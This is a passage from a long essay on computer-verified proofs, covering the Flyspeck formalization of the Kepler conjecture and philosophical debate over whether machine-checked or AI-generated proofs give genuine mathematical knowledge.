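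The gap was in the main estimate, the most difficult part of the text. Seen from the central ball, its neighbours are points on a sphere, and the lines joining close neighbours divide the sphere into regions. The estimate was for regions bounded by a single polygon, but some regions could also contain an island, such as a triangle of neighbours with no line to the outer boundary. The original proof dealt with these by sliding the island across the sphere until one of its points was close enough to a point outside the island to add a line. The slide didn't change the quantities in the estimate, so the proof seemed to lose no generality.

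But another ball could have stopped the island before there was a new line to add. A point on the island might come to distance 2 from another centre, so that the two balls touched, while a line between two other neighbours still separated them. In 2009 Hales and colleagues proved, in about thirteen pages, that this never happens. They suppose that two such centres are exactly 2 apart and show that any line separating them must be longer than 2.91. Lines that long occur only beside certain kinds of region, and those regions keep the two centres more than 2 apart.

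So the original claim was true, but its published proof didn't establish it. The same article lists many smaller corrections, most of them misprints, such as a constant printed as 0.2274 instead of 0.02274. A few are more serious. One lemma relied on a bound that did not follow from the theorem cited for it, and the repair needed several new computer calculations.

The most serious error anyone found was in the part written for people to read, although the referees had worried most about the computations. The same was true of Appel and Haken's proof. The Java program that listed the graphs also had a bug, which formalization exposed. The 1998 run never reached the faulty lines, so its list was complete, but the bug left two graphs out of an early draft of the blueprint.

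### What Flyspeck verified

The team formalized a rewritten version of the 1998 proof. By 2007 Hales's expanded text had reached nearly 600 pages, and he feared it would reach 1,000. Then Christian Marchal introduced a different way of dividing space, which made the text much shorter but required more cases and longer calculations. Hales rewrote the proof around it. He and Ferguson had used computers in 1998 for what they could not manage by hand, but in the new proof he used them wherever they could replace a laborious lemma.

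More than twenty people contributed, mostly in Munich, Pittsburgh and Hanoi. Hales put a cash bounty on each of about 700 lemmas. The project took about 20 person-years of work, as he had predicted, and finished on 10 August 2014. The proof has four parts.

| Part | Proof assistant | Size | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical text | HOL Light | about 700 lemmas | about 5 hours |
| List of tame graphs | Isabelle | 18,762 graphs | a few hours |
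| Linear programs | HOL Light | 43,078 programs | about 15 hours |
| Nonlinear inequalities | HOL Light | over 23,000, after splitting | about 5,000 processor-hours |

Gertrud Bauer and Tobias Nipkow took the Java program that lists the tame graphs, rewrote it in Isabelle's logic, and proved that it cannot miss one. They let it include some graphs that are not tame, because these only add work later, while a missing tame graph could hide a counterexample. The program grows each graph from a polygon by adding one face at a time and abandons any that can no longer become tame. The final version goes through about two billion complete and partial graphs. The 1998 list had 5,128 graphs, many of them duplicates, and Bauer and Nipkow first cut it to 2,771. It later grew to 18,762 because Marchal's method changed the definition of tame.

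Gonthier's team had also proved a program correct and then run it, but inside Coq. Isabelle instead translates the program into ML, an ordinary programming language, runs it there and accepts the answer as a theorem. This is much faster, but it means trusting the translation and the ML system as well as Isabelle's kernel.

The team solved the linear programs with ordinary software and used HOL Light to check the results, so the software did not have to be trusted. Suppose the constraints are x − 1.42y ≤ 3.15, x + y ≤ 6 and x ≥ 5. A solver can show that they are inconsistent by supplying the multipliers 1, 1.42 and 2.42. Adding the first constraint to 1.42 times the second gives 2.42x ≤ 11.67, which contradicts 2.42 times the third, 2.42x ≥ 12.1. HOL Light can check this with only multiplication and addition. Real constraints contain numbers such as √2 and π, so the procedure first replaces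 these with nearby decimals, rounded in the direction that can only admit more solutions.

The inequalities were the largest challenge. HOL Light proves every addition and multiplication in the check as a theorem instead of relying on the processor's rounded arithmetic. This makes the calculation slower by orders of magnitude. Alexey Solovyev, who wrote the procedure, split the task in two. An ordinary program first searches for a good way to divide each box and the lowest sufficient precision, and HOL Light then checks only the choices that worked. He also stored large addition and multiplication tables as theorems so that HOL Light could look up results. The team ran the checks on Microsoft's cloud in July and August 2014. A second run at Radboud University that October took 9,370 processor-hours and gave identical results.

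### How the parts fit together

In one session, HOL Light proved that the Kepler conjecture is true if the nonlinear inequalities hold and the list of tame graphs is complete. The team had to establish both conditions outside that session, and no single run of a proof assistant has produced the whole theorem.

The inequalities came from about 600 separate HOL Light sessions. HOL Light normally accepts a theorem from another session only after repeating its proof, so the team built a modified version that skips this step. It computes a short fingerprint from the theorem and every definition, type and axiom behind it, and accepts the theorem only if the fingerprints match. This guards against combining theorems from sessions that define the same term differently. The team used the modified version only to collect the inequalities into one theorem.

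The graph list came from Isabelle, and someone translated the Isabelle statement, with all its definitions, into HOL Light by hand. HOL Light treats the result as an assumption. If the translated definition of "tame" were slightly looser than the original, the assumption would cover graphs that the Isabelle proof did not. Hales and colleagues called this manual translation their greatest vulnerability to error, though they noted that it was rote and involved no mathematical reasoning. Both systems also read the list from the same file. The two logics are closely related, and the statement concerns only finite objects, so a faithful translation would be true in one system exactly when it is true in the other.

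### Auditing the final theorem

Rerunning half a million lines of proof scripts shows that they still work, but not that they prove the right theorem or that nobody has slipped in an extra axiom. In *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics* (2016), Mark Adams proposed a more thorough check and tried it on the main text of Flyspeck.

Adams first ran the scripts in a version of HOL Light that records every basic step, about 1.3 billion in total. A different proof assistant, HOL Zero, which Adams had designed for trustworthiness rather than for finding proofs, then replayed the record in about six hours. A bare copy of HOL Light replayed it in just over half an hour. Both systems produced the same final theorem, and the replay added no axioms to HOL Zero's list.

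It remained to read what the theorem says. A packing is a set of points, the centres of the balls, in which any two are at least 2 apart. The formal statement says that for every packing there is a number c such that, for every r from 1 upwards, a sphere of radius r around the origin contains at most

πr³/√18 + cr²

centres. Each ball has volume 4π/3 and the sphere has volume 4πr³/3. Multiplying the number of centres by the first and dividing by the second gives a density of at most π/√18 + c/r. The term c/r allows for balls near the boundary and shrinks towards zero as the sphere grows. Since √18 = 3√2, the limit is Kepler's density. A reader also has to check the definitions of distance, π and so on, and the team published a list of their expected properties to help.

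Adams also showed why reading the scripts would be a poor substitute. He altered one so that it appeared to prove a false trigonometric formula, with a fourth power in place of a square. To do this, he used a function in the project's setup files that could bypass HOL Light's kernel. A reviewer could easily miss such a change among so many lines, but the altered script would fail in the version that records steps.

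Adams had worked on Flyspeck, so his audit was not independent, as he says himself. It was also partial, because he replayed only the proof of the main text, which takes the results of all three computations as assumptions, and he did not review those assumptions in detail. He thought a month of computer time might be enough to replay the 600 inequality sessions together, but the Isabelle part would first need substantial reworking. At least three groups, including Josef Urban and an anonymous referee, have rerun every part of Flyspeck, which makes a hardware fault or a missing file very unlikely. The reruns offer less protection against a mistake in the hand translation, since they all use the same translation.

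Some descriptions of the result are therefore a little too strong. The journal version of *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Adams et al., 2017) says that the replay in HOL Zero effectively eliminates any risk of error in the proof, but this can apply only to the part that Adams replayed. The publisher's summary, Cambridge University Press' *Proving the Kepler Conjecture*, says that the work completely settles whether the proof is valid. The team was more careful about the 1998 proof. They had formalized a different one, correcting hundreds of small errors along the way, and said they could not assert that the original text or code was free of mistakes. Even so, the remaining doubts about the theorem are small and specific. A sceptic can check the hand translation by comparing a list of definitions, which is far more manageable than the job that twelve referees could not finish.

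### What Hales would do differently

In the retrospective, Hales still calls the hand translation the weakest link in the project. Others have made some progress towards removing it. In unpublished work from 2018, Freek Wiedijk automatically translated the graph classification out of Isabelle, and John Harrison turned the result into HOL Light definitions. Solovyev's experiments suggest that HOL Light could then check the list in about 3,000 hours. Someone would still have to confirm that Harrison's definitions agree with the ones Hales used.

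Hales traces much of the trouble to the decision to define a plane graph in the Isabelle proof as anything that a certain procedure can draw. The procedure comes from a program he wrote around 1993 without verification in mind. The rest of Flyspeck uses a different definition, based on Euler's formula, so he had to prove that the two were compatible. He found it very unpleasant to verify a program that had been translated from Java to ML to Isabelle to HOL Light, and concludes that nobody should try to verify code that wasn't written to be verified.

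He is pleased that such a loose international collaboration worked, but less satisfied with the result as mathematics that others can build on. Contributors proved most lemmas only in the form that Flyspeck needed, and the project ended up with three slightly different libraries for handling lists. Keeping the readable text and the formal scripts consistent took considerable effort, and for a second version he would want software that generates the formal text from the readable one.

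Hales does not think the proof is close to its best form. He had enormous freedom in choosing the inequalities, and the present collection is in no sense optimal. In a 2002 lecture, *Sphere Packings in 3 Dimensions*, he had already admitted that the 1998 proof was not one "from the book", Paul Erdős's phrase for the most elegant proof of a theorem, and proposed looking for a simpler one. His suggestions in the retrospective are mostly about computation. They include better ways of dividing the boxes, sharing calculations between similar inequalities, and perhaps using machine learning to find a set of inequalities that takes less computation to verify. He hopes these will let the whole verification run on a single laptop instead of a cloud of processors.

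## The view that an unreadable proof is an experiment

Nobody could read through the whole Kepler verification, even if it ran on one laptop. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that relying on a computation nobody can read through makes a proof partly an experiment. He was writing about the four-colour theorem, but his argument applies to any computer-assisted proof.

### Tymoczko's argument

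In *The Crucial Role of Proof*, Womack (1993) defends the traditional view of proof against Tymoczko and sets out the four steps of the argument in detail.

1. A mathematical proof is convincing, surveyable and formalizable.
2. Nobody can survey the four-colour proof, because nobody can check by hand that all the configurations are reducible.
3. Mathematicians accept that part because a computer ran a program and reported success. They trust the report because they have evidence that the machine and the program are reliable, and this evidence is empirical, meaning that it comes from observation.
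4. So either nobody has proved the theorem, or the word "proof" now covers arguments that rest partly on experiments.

Tymoczko chose the second option, since mathematicians had in fact accepted the theorem.

In the first step, "convincing" describes how mathematicians react to a proof, and the other two properties, surveyability and formalizability, are supposed to explain why. A proof counts as surveyable even if checking it takes months, and as formalizable if someone could turn it into a formal derivation. In 1979 mathematicians rarely wrote out such derivations. They usually believed that one existed because a surveyable argument had persuaded them. Tymoczko pointed out that for the four-colour theorem, the only reason to believe a derivation existed was the proof that contained the computer run. Gonthier's team has since produced a machine-checked proof, but people know it is complete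 because Coq accepted it, and Coq's check is also a computer run.

Philosophers call knowledge a priori if it does not rest on observation and a posteriori if it does. Tymoczko allowed that people know a priori that the theorem follows if all the configurations are reducible. But he argued that they know only a posteriori that the configurations are reducible, so they know the theorem only a posteriori too. Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, list the traditional beliefs that Tymoczko thought mathematicians would have to give up or modify: that people know all theorems a priori, that mathematics has no empirical content, that it relies on proofs alone, and that no result in natural science is as certain as a theorem.

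To explain what it means to appeal to a computer, Tymoczko imagined a community of mathematicians on Mars. One of them, Simon, is a genius who proves many results that the others can confirm. At difficult points he writes that the proof is too long to give but that he has verified it, and the others can't always fill in the missing steps. They come to trust him so much that they use his results in their own proofs, with "Simon says" as the justification. Tymoczko argued that if people on Earth would accept a computer's output but not Simon's, it must be because they have evidence that computers are reliable. According to Celebratio Mathematica, some critics of Appel and Haken asked how "the computer says" differed from "it is true because von Neumann says it is".

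Womack replies that people know how computers work and have no idea how Simon does. It is true that a reader can study the reducibility program and prove that its method is correct, and cannot do this for Simon. But a proof about the method does not establish that a particular machine carried it out without a fault in 1976, so the reader still needs evidence about machines.

### Whether a proof has to be surveyable

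Paul Teller, another philosopher, rejected the first step in 1980. He agreed that surveyability is valuable, because people who cannot survey a proof have trouble making sure it is correct. But he held that surveyability is a way of checking proofs and not part of what makes an argument a proof. On his view, if a good mathematician writes an argument that Teller cannot follow, it is still a proof in the ordinary sense, provided it contains no mistake. Mathematicians had already extended their means of checking with pencil and paper, logarithm tables and calculators, and Teller saw the computer as one more extension.

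Tymoczko's definition also makes the status of an argument depend on human biology. Womack notes that if a working life allows sixty years for reading, an argument that takes slightly less time to read would be a proof and one that takes slightly more would not. The definition would also count the recent Riemann proof as surveyable, since reading it would take sixteen years, well within a lifetime, but hardly anyone would call it that.

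Tymoczko used "survey" ambiguously. Secco and Pereira find that he used it to mean taking in a proof at a glance, checking it step by step, and doing the calculations by hand. They borrow a distinction from the philosopher O. Bradley Bassler. A proof is locally surveyable if someone can check every step, and globally surveyable if someone can grasp why the steps are enough to prove the theorem. Appel and Haken's proof is globally surveyable, since a reader can see that an unavoidable set of reducible configurations would settle the question. But it is not locally surveyable, and the second step of Tymoczko's argument requires only that.

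Israel Krakowski claimed that the computer had surveyed the proof, since it went through every step. Tymoczko answered that admitting computers to the American Mathematical Society would not solve the problem, because people would still need a reason to trust them.

Appel gave a more practical reply in 1984. He called a proof "easily replicable" if its computations repeat a few simple algorithms that an interested reader could program without much effort. He thought the computer part of the four-colour proof met this standard, and that he could also present the proof in a form that one mathematician could check by hand in a lifetime. The claim about checking by hand is hard to reconcile with his and Haken's estimate of five years for a single difficult configuration. The claim about replicability is reasonable, and other people did write independent programs. But scientists also ask that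 experiments be easy to replicate, so Appel's standard doesn't distinguish the proof from an experiment.

Teller's objection therefore refutes the first step but not the second. An argument can be a proof without being surveyable, and the four-colour proof is not surveyable. This leaves open what sort of reason people have for believing a proof they cannot check themselves.

### Trust in calculations

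Tymoczko's model of a proof known a priori was the one Carl Friedrich Gauss is supposed to have found for the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100. If the numbers from 1 to 50 are written in a row, with 100 down to 51 beneath them, each of the fifty columns adds up to 101, so the total is 50 × 101 = 5050. Tymoczko held that a proof like this contains everything a reader needs to be convinced.

Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker disagreed, arguing that long calculations by hand already rest on empirical trust and that Appel and Haken therefore introduced nothing new by using a machine. A person who accepts 5050 also has to believe that the method of multiplication is sound, that whoever used it followed it correctly, and that the figure reported is the one the calculation gave. None of this is written in the two rows. A defender of a priori knowledge might answer that each small step of a calculation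 is obvious, so the whole chain needs no outside support. Detlefsen and Luker replied that the steps are mechanical and require no insight, and that people perform them on physical marks, which they can misread or miscopy.

Womack retells an episode that supports them. Two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, announced contradictory results about the same object, each with a proof full of complex calculations. The groups exchanged proofs and looked hard for errors, but neither found any. Then a third group produced a proof that agreed with the American result, and the Japanese group reconsidered its own. An independent repetition did more to settle the matter than reading by motivated experts, which had failed to settle it, as might also happen in a laboratory.

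Margarita Levin posed a dilemma. Suppose the people of China divide a long calculation among themselves, so that no individual could survey the whole. If the result is an ordinary proof, it is unclear why giving the same steps to a computer would turn it into an experiment. If the result is an experiment, the computer isn't what makes it one, and many proofs that everyone regards as traditional would be experiments too. The classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of a large area of algebra, comes close to Levin's case because so many people contributed parts of it. Daniel Gorenstein, who worked on it, thought people were incapable of presenting a closely reasoned argument of several hundred pages with absolute accuracy.

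Tymoczko conceded that traditional proofs also depend on empirical conditions, but insisted that computers give a different kind of guarantee. Womack finds no account of the difference and thinks it is one of degree, because more things can go wrong with a computer than with a pencil. The two differ in at least one other way. Someone who works through Gauss's argument depends on their eyesight and memory but has the argument in front of them, whereas someone who reads that a program has finished has only the report. Tyler Burge later denied that relying on such a report makes the knowledge empirical. If Burge is wrong, the third step is true of the four-colour theorem, but it is also true of anyone who looks up a logarithm in a table.

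Even then, a theorem known a posteriori need not be doubtful. According to Secco and Pereira, the logician Dag Prawitz agrees with Tymoczko that people know the four-colour theorem only a posteriori, but adds that a computer's report of a proof may deserve more trust than a person's. The history supports him, since the worst errors in both the four-colour and the Kepler proofs were in the parts done by hand.

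Tymoczko gave one more example to suggest that trust in computers is fragile. Imagine that a supercomputer reports a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, with a proof too long and complex for anyone to understand in detail. Mathematicians would surely hesitate to abandon arithmetic. Womack agrees, but points out that they would be extremely sceptical of a handwritten proof of a contradiction too. Their hesitation would come from how firmly they believe that arithmetic is consistent, and would be little evidence that they distrust computers in particular.

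### Wittgenstein on proofs and experiments

Wittgenstein had separated proofs from experiments decades earlier, for reasons other than reliability. In *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*, he requires that a proof be easy to reproduce and that people can recognise it as the same proof when they meet it again. A copy may be in different handwriting or a different colour, as long as it keeps what is essential. Felix Mühlhölzer, whose reading Secco and Pereira draw on, adds that reproducing a proof is like reproducing a picture.

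A proof is like a picture in that copying it includes copying its result. Anyone who copies Gauss's two rows also reproduces the fifty columns and their total. If a column in the copy adds up to 102, the copyist has made a mistake in copying the proof and has not discovered anything about numbers. Someone who weighs a stone again, however, has to wait to see the result, and a new reading might reveal something about the stone or the scale.

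Wittgenstein concluded that an unsurveyable process cannot serve as a proof. If he could not survey how he reached a number, he could record that this number had come out, but he would not know what was supposed to come out, so the record would not confirm anything. Tymoczko worried that the computer might have made a mistake, but Wittgenstein's objection would apply even to a machine that never made one.

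Stuart Shanker used these ideas in 1987 to reach a more drastic conclusion than Tymoczko's. He held that proofs and experiments belong to different categories, so it makes no sense to say that experiments have entered mathematics or that the concept of proof has stretched to include them. He also held that readers of a proof must be able to grasp the rule that connects its steps. In his view, Appel and Haken only described a set of configurations and what a computer did with them, so they had an empirical solution to the four-colour problem but no theorem.

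Secco and Pereira answer that a description of a procedure can also serve as a rule for carrying it out. A reader who understands the reducibility test knows what to do with any configuration, and someone who began applying the test by hand would be calculating. The task would be tedious and impossible to finish alone, but it would in no way resemble a scientific experiment. They cite a line from Wittgenstein's earlier *Tractatus*, "Calculation is not an experiment." On their reading, people need to be able to survey the procedure but need not survey each run.

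Shimamoto's recheck of Heesch's configuration supports them. When the computer contradicted Heesch's list, one of the two answers had to be a mistake. Nobody averaged the results or suggested that the configuration was reducible on one occasion and not on the other. Shelley Stillwell, another reader of Wittgenstein, treats this as a mark of calculation, because a mistake nullifies a calculation, whereas two careful experiments can give different results and both be valid.

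But Secco and Pereira's answer gives up part of what Wittgenstein asked for. A reader who understands the test still has to learn from a printout that a configuration with 199,291 ring colourings passed it, and has no picture containing the result that they can copy. The computer run is a calculation, as Secco and Pereira say, but the reader learns its outcome by observation. Shanker writes as if this observation meant that the run was not a calculation.

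The word "experiment" fits the search for the proof much better than the proof itself. Before they had an unavoidable set, Appel and Haken could not know that configurations with rings of 14 or less would be enough. If the set had needed rings of 20, the computation would have been too large to carry out. Tymoczko noted that they relied on a probabilistic argument, which suggested that rings of 17 would be enough and that rings of 14 probably would be too. They used this argument to decide where to direct computer time, but it is not part of the published proof.

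### Whether the concept of proof has changed

Tymoczko's conclusion depends on the first step, so it fails if Teller is right that surveyability was never part of the concept of proof. Swart (1980), who had worked on the four-colour problem, offered a reply that concedes more to the critics. Swart argued that it is reasonable to regard all mathematical truths as a priori, however people arrive at them, and introduced a category of statement between a conjecture and a theorem. Mathematicians could then admit that they were not fully sure of a result without calling it an empirical fact.

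Such a category would have suited the Kepler conjecture in 2003, when the referees were 99 per cent confident and could not go further, but it is harder to apply in general. As Swart himself observed, a proof by cases may involve a few cases that anyone can check in their head or so many that only a computer can check them, and there is no obvious point at which a result should stop being called a theorem. Mathematicians have not adopted the category for the four-colour result, which they call a theorem.

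Womack also finds it odd to say that people know the five-colour theorem a priori and the four-colour theorem only a posteriori, when both seem to be the same sort of fact about the same graphs. This objection is weaker than it looks, because "a priori" can describe how a person knows something, and two people can know one fact in different ways, as when one multiplies two numbers on paper and the other reads the answer off a calculator. Saul Kripke, who argued that people can learn some necessary truths only through experience, mentioned the use of computers to establish mathematical statements.

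A method that can give a wrong answer even when everything works is a better candidate for a change in the concept of proof. Womack discusses one such method, Michael Rabin's test for prime numbers, as do Detlefsen and Luker. If n is prime, every whole number between 1 and n passes a certain check, and if n is not prime, at least half of them fail. A computer checks k of these numbers, picked at random, so an n that isn't prime has at most a 1 in 2ᵏ chance of passing every check. For k = 50, that is less than 1 in 10¹⁵. Detlefsen and Luker would accept this as a proof, while granting that it would drastically change what a proof is. Appel and Haken's computation does not depend on chance. If the program was right and the machine followed it, the configurations are reducible.

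### Proofs generated by AI systems

In September 2026, the logician Enayat revisited Wittgenstein's requirement, asking what happens to it when AI systems write the proofs. Enayat expects mathematicians to learn new methods from some of these proofs and teach them to others, but thinks the likelier outcome is a flood of esoteric arguments, many of them certified by proof assistants, with human understanding far behind. Enayat asks whether surveyability will disappear as the sources of a proof become too scattered to trace, and whether people can hope to remain the final judges of understanding and significance once machines do much of the reproducing and checking.

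Surveyability in Wittgenstein's sense is a property of the proof as written, so the worry about sources is a separate one. A two-page argument from an AI system can be as easy to copy and recognise as one by Gauss, even if nobody knows how the system found it. Enayat regrets that there may be no group of people to ask "how did you come up with that?" This is a loss for anyone who wants to learn how to find proofs, but mathematicians have the same difficulty when a proof's author is dead.

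The Riemann proof fails Wittgenstein's test because of its text. Wittgenstein wanted people to recognise the same proof in another hand, which means knowing which differences matter. A reader can tell that two differently worded versions of Gauss's argument are the same proof. Anyone can quickly copy the Riemann proof's files, and a program can confirm that two 17-million-line copies match character by character, but this comparison doesn't show whether two differently worded versions are the same proof.

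Tymoczko's example of Simon is also more realistic now than it was in 1979. An AI system that announced a theorem without an argument would be in Simon's position, and its record on other problems would be the main reason to believe it. Alpöge released a complete derivation, so nobody has to rely on the record of the system that helped write it. The third step of Tymoczko's argument still applies, but the evidence needed is now about the programs that checked the derivation and the machines that ran them.

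## The view that computer checking gives ordinary mathematical knowledge

Anyone who accepts a machine-checked proof depends on the program and the machine working properly. Tymoczko concluded that their knowledge therefore rests on observation, but in 1998 Tyler Burge argued that this does not follow. People also depend on memory when they work through a long proof, and hardly anyone thinks that remembering a lemma makes a mathematician's knowledge rest on observation.

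### A priori warrant and entitlement

Burge applies "a priori" to warrants, where a warrant is the support that makes a belief more than a lucky guess. *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori* (Graham 2018) explains that on this view a warrant is a priori if its force comes from reason or understanding and not from the senses. Such a warrant can still support a false belief, and experience can take it away. Suppose a student adds some numbers in her head and then learns that she has a fever that muddles people's arithmetic. She now has an empirical reason to distrust the total, but her original warrant came from the adding, not from evidence that she was well.

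The senses can also be necessary for a belief without supporting it. Begby mentions diagrams in geometry in *Cognition through Understanding*, a review of Burge's essays. Someone may need to see a drawing to understand why a theorem holds, but their belief is then based on what they have understood.

Burge also separates justification, which consists of reasons a person has, from entitlement, which is a warrant that does not consist of reasons. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, a person can have an entitlement without understanding it or even having the concept. A small child who sees a dog is entitled to believe that a dog is there, though the child cannot explain why eyesight is trustworthy. The capacity that produces the belief must be reliable in normal conditions, and good reasons for doubt override the entitlement.

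### Relying on memory, on people and on computers

Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, illustrate Burge's argument with a mathematician who needs a lemma halfway through a proof and remembers having proved it already. She relies on the reasoning she remembers, without adding the premise that her memory is reliable. If she needed that premise, mathematical papers would be full of claims about their authors' memories, and their results would be empirical. Burge calls this purely preservative memory, because it keeps a conclusion available together with whatever warrant it had. Without it, nobody could follow a chain of reasoning with too many steps to hold in mind at once.

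In 1993 Burge had extended the idea to other people. His Acceptance Principle is that a person may believe what they understand someone to be telling them, unless they have stronger reasons not to. He argued that intelligible statements are a sign of thought, which is a sign of a rational source, and that people can generally rely on such sources for the truth. Most people first learned Pythagoras's theorem by being told it, without seeing the proof. Burge held that if the teacher knew the theorem a priori, the pupil could too.

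Appel and Haken designed the reasoning that their program carried out, and could have done any part of it themselves. They could in principle have said at any moment which case the machine was working on and what stage it had reached. Duede and Davey call such a process mathematically transparent. (They describe the program as checking that 1,834 graphs are four-colourable. It actually tested configurations for reducibility, but the argument works equally well for that.) In his 1998 argument, Burge counts a computer used in this way as a resource for reason, like memory. A thermometer is different, because trusting it goes beyond reasoning. On this view Appel and Haken did not need the premise that computers are reliable, as long as they had no reason to think that theirs was malfunctioning. Testing the program helped to establish that they had a device capable of doing their reasoning, but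 the tests were not part of the argument for the theorem.

One difficulty is that large programs tend to contain mistakes, as everyone who works with them knows. This is a standing reason for doubt, and Burge's entitlement no longer applies when there is such a reason. Someone who wants to trust a particular program then needs evidence that it is correct, so the argument again depends on Tymoczko's premise about reliability. One way to limit the problem is to reduce the amount of software that anyone has to trust.

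### One checker for every proof

In 2007, Konstantine Arkoudas and Selmer Bringsjord argued that some computerized proofs give the same kind of justification as surveyable ones. They did not rely on Burge's claim about a priori knowledge through testimony, which they thought was implausible on its face. In their view, people debating the four-colour theorem had confused searching for a proof with checking it. If a proof assistant follows the de Bruijn criterion, people have to trust only its small checker, which is the same for every theorem, and not the custom-written code used in the search. They took Gonthier's 2005 proof as evidence that the method worked in practice.

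The checker still runs on hardware, which is difficult to verify. Arkoudas and Bringsjord answered that people would need to verify only one device, which would do one simple job and could omit the features that make fast processors hard to verify. Their answer describes what is possible, but in practice people run proof assistants on ordinary computers.

They also considered statements too long for anyone to take in, such as an equation with an enormous number on each side. A person can still know such a statement under a description, such as "the proposition established by the proof I just checked". This knowledge is thin, because the person may be unable to say what the proposition is without pointing to a file.

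Gonthier's proof fits their method imperfectly, because Coq has to run the reducibility program as part of the check. HOL Light, whose kernel checks only single steps, comes closer.

### Why ordinary proofs are reliable

Formal derivations are fragile because a single wrong step means there is no derivation. Avigad (2020), in *Reliability of mathematical inference*, asks how people can do mathematics reliably if the correctness of an ordinary proof depends on whether such a fragile object exists. If a reader has a 1 per cent chance of misjudging each step, the chance of judging 100 steps correctly is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. For 200 steps it is about 13 per cent, and for 400 it is below 2 per cent. The main text of Flyspeck came to about 1.3 billion basic steps. To have a 99 per cent chance of checking them all without a mistake, a person would need an error rate of no more than about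 one in 130 billion steps.

Avigad answers that mathematicians organize ordinary proofs so that readers have less to check, can find mistakes more easily, and have more than one route to a conclusion. They don't read these proofs as long strings of steps. When a proof resembles a familiar one, readers need to attend mainly to the differences. When a proof is divided into lemmas, a mistake in one may leave the others valid. If three independent routes to a result each have a 25 per cent chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is 1 in 64.

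Mathematicians also keep a stock of examples for testing claims. Suppose a proof about shuffling cards uses the rule (ab)² = a²b², which is true for numbers. Let a swap the first two of three cards and b swap the last two. Doing either shuffle twice restores the order, so a²b² changes nothing. But (ab)² means doing a, b, a, b in turn, which takes 1, 2, 3 to 2, 1, 3, then 2, 3, 1, then 3, 2, 1, and finally 3, 1, 2. The rule is therefore false for shuffles, and a reader can see this without examining any other line of the proof.

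These habits explain how a paper can contain mistakes and still be good evidence for its theorem. *Mathematical Proof Between Generations* (2022) says that many errors in published proofs are trivial and that a reader can repair them by adding a missing step. The gap in the Kepler proof took thirteen pages to fill, but the rest of the argument survived.

Avigad's account assumes that a correct proof is one that someone could formalize. *Accepted proofs* (2023) replies that there is no consensus for this view of mathematical truth, and asks which formalization would be the right one. Avigad does not think we have to single one out. A correct argument usually has many formalizations, and having several possible ways to formalize it makes it more likely that at least one formalization exists.

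A kernel is reliable because it applies a few rules the same way every time, but it can't notice that a lemma looks suspicious or test it on a small case. The mathematician William Thurston observed in *On proof and progress in mathematics* that people are not very good at checking formal correctness but are quite good at detecting possible weaknesses. Machine checking therefore covers the part that people do worst, and a theorem that has passed both human and machine checks has better support than one that has passed only one of them.

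### A refereed paper and a Lean proof of the same theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, with part of the argument in a companion paper he wrote with Richard Taylor. Anthropic has since generated a 13-million-line Lean formalization of the theorem. A mathematician from another field has to trust different things to rely on the 1995 proof than to rely on the formalization.

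| | Refereed paper | Lean proof |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the theorem | The reader's grasp of the statement | The match between the formal statement and Fermat's claim |
| Steps of the argument | Wiles, Taylor and the referees | The kernel |
| Earlier results | The authors and referees of the papers cited, and of the papers those cite | Nothing further, if the derivation includes them |
| Starting points | Assumptions common in the field | The axioms that Lean lists for the theorem |
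| Physical means | Eyesight, memory and print | Compiler, processor and storage |
| Whether anyone did the check | The journal's word | Someone's word, or the reader's own run |

Paper proofs and Lean proofs differ most in how they treat earlier results. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard has argued that no single person understands the whole proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, according to *In mathematics, what counts as a proof?* in the student newspaper Varsity. A reader of the paper proof therefore relies on a long chain of people, most of whom they have never met. A Lean proof must prove each earlier result it uses or list it as an assumption, rather than simply cite it.

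The Lean proof is at a greater disadvantage when it comes to whether its formal statement captures the meaning of the theorem. DeDeo and Duede point out that people come to trust formal definitions partly by testing them on cases with known answers, much as programmers test code. They call this testing quasi-empirical, and it gives inductive support rather than deductive certainty. Fermat's Last Theorem leaves little room for error here, because its statement needs only whole numbers, addition and powers. The Riemann hypothesis needs much more, including the complex numbers and a definition of the zeta function.

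Both columns contain things people learn by observation. If these make knowledge of the Lean proof empirical, they make knowledge of the refereed paper empirical too, at least for anyone who hasn't personally checked every result it uses. This comparison doesn't show that either gives a priori knowledge. Detlefsen and Luker accepted much the same comparison and concluded that mathematics had been partly empirical all along.

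Being as reliable as a paper would not be enough to make something a proof. In *Proofs, Reliable Processes, and Justification in Mathematics*, Hamami (2020) describes an argument that proof has no special standing, because fallible people may carry out deductions less reliably than they apply some non-deductive methods. Rabin's test for prime numbers could be one such method, but unlike a kernel, it can give a wrong answer even when everything works as intended.

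### Authority, rational sources and communities

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 articles of new mathematics, many of them with Lean files. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, responded in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). Friedman believes claims that Lean has verified, but regards believing them as basically an appeal to authority. Friedman takes from Descartes the standard that people do not know a result is true until they have studied it and convinced themselves.

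This fairly describes someone who reads an announcement that Lean accepted a proof. Someone who downloads the files and runs a checker no longer has to trust the company, though they still have to trust the people who wrote and examined the checker. Friedman's standard would also mean that mathematicians don't know most of the results they cite, and that perhaps nobody knows Fermat's Last Theorem from the published papers.

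Burge himself has weakened the case that testimony can give a priori knowledge. He had argued that a listener's warrant does not rest on perception, because it can survive misperceiving the words. By 2011 he had changed his mind. He now thinks the warrant survives only because people presume so heavily that perception is reliable, and that all knowledge from testimony is therefore at least slightly empirical. The same reasoning seems to apply to a person who reads on a screen that a checker found no errors, in which case that person's knowledge is not purely a priori. But the empirical part is only that the screen shows certain words, which is a much weaker claim than Tymoczko's premise that computers have proved reliable.

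One can also question whether a computer is the right kind of source. The Acceptance Principle depends on signs of thought, and a kernel compares symbols without understanding them. Duede and Davey would answer that the kernel mechanizes reasoning that people already do, which is why they require the process to be transparent. But entitlement does not usually require anyone to understand how the source works. People are entitled to rely on memory even though nobody can say in detail how a brain stores a lemma.

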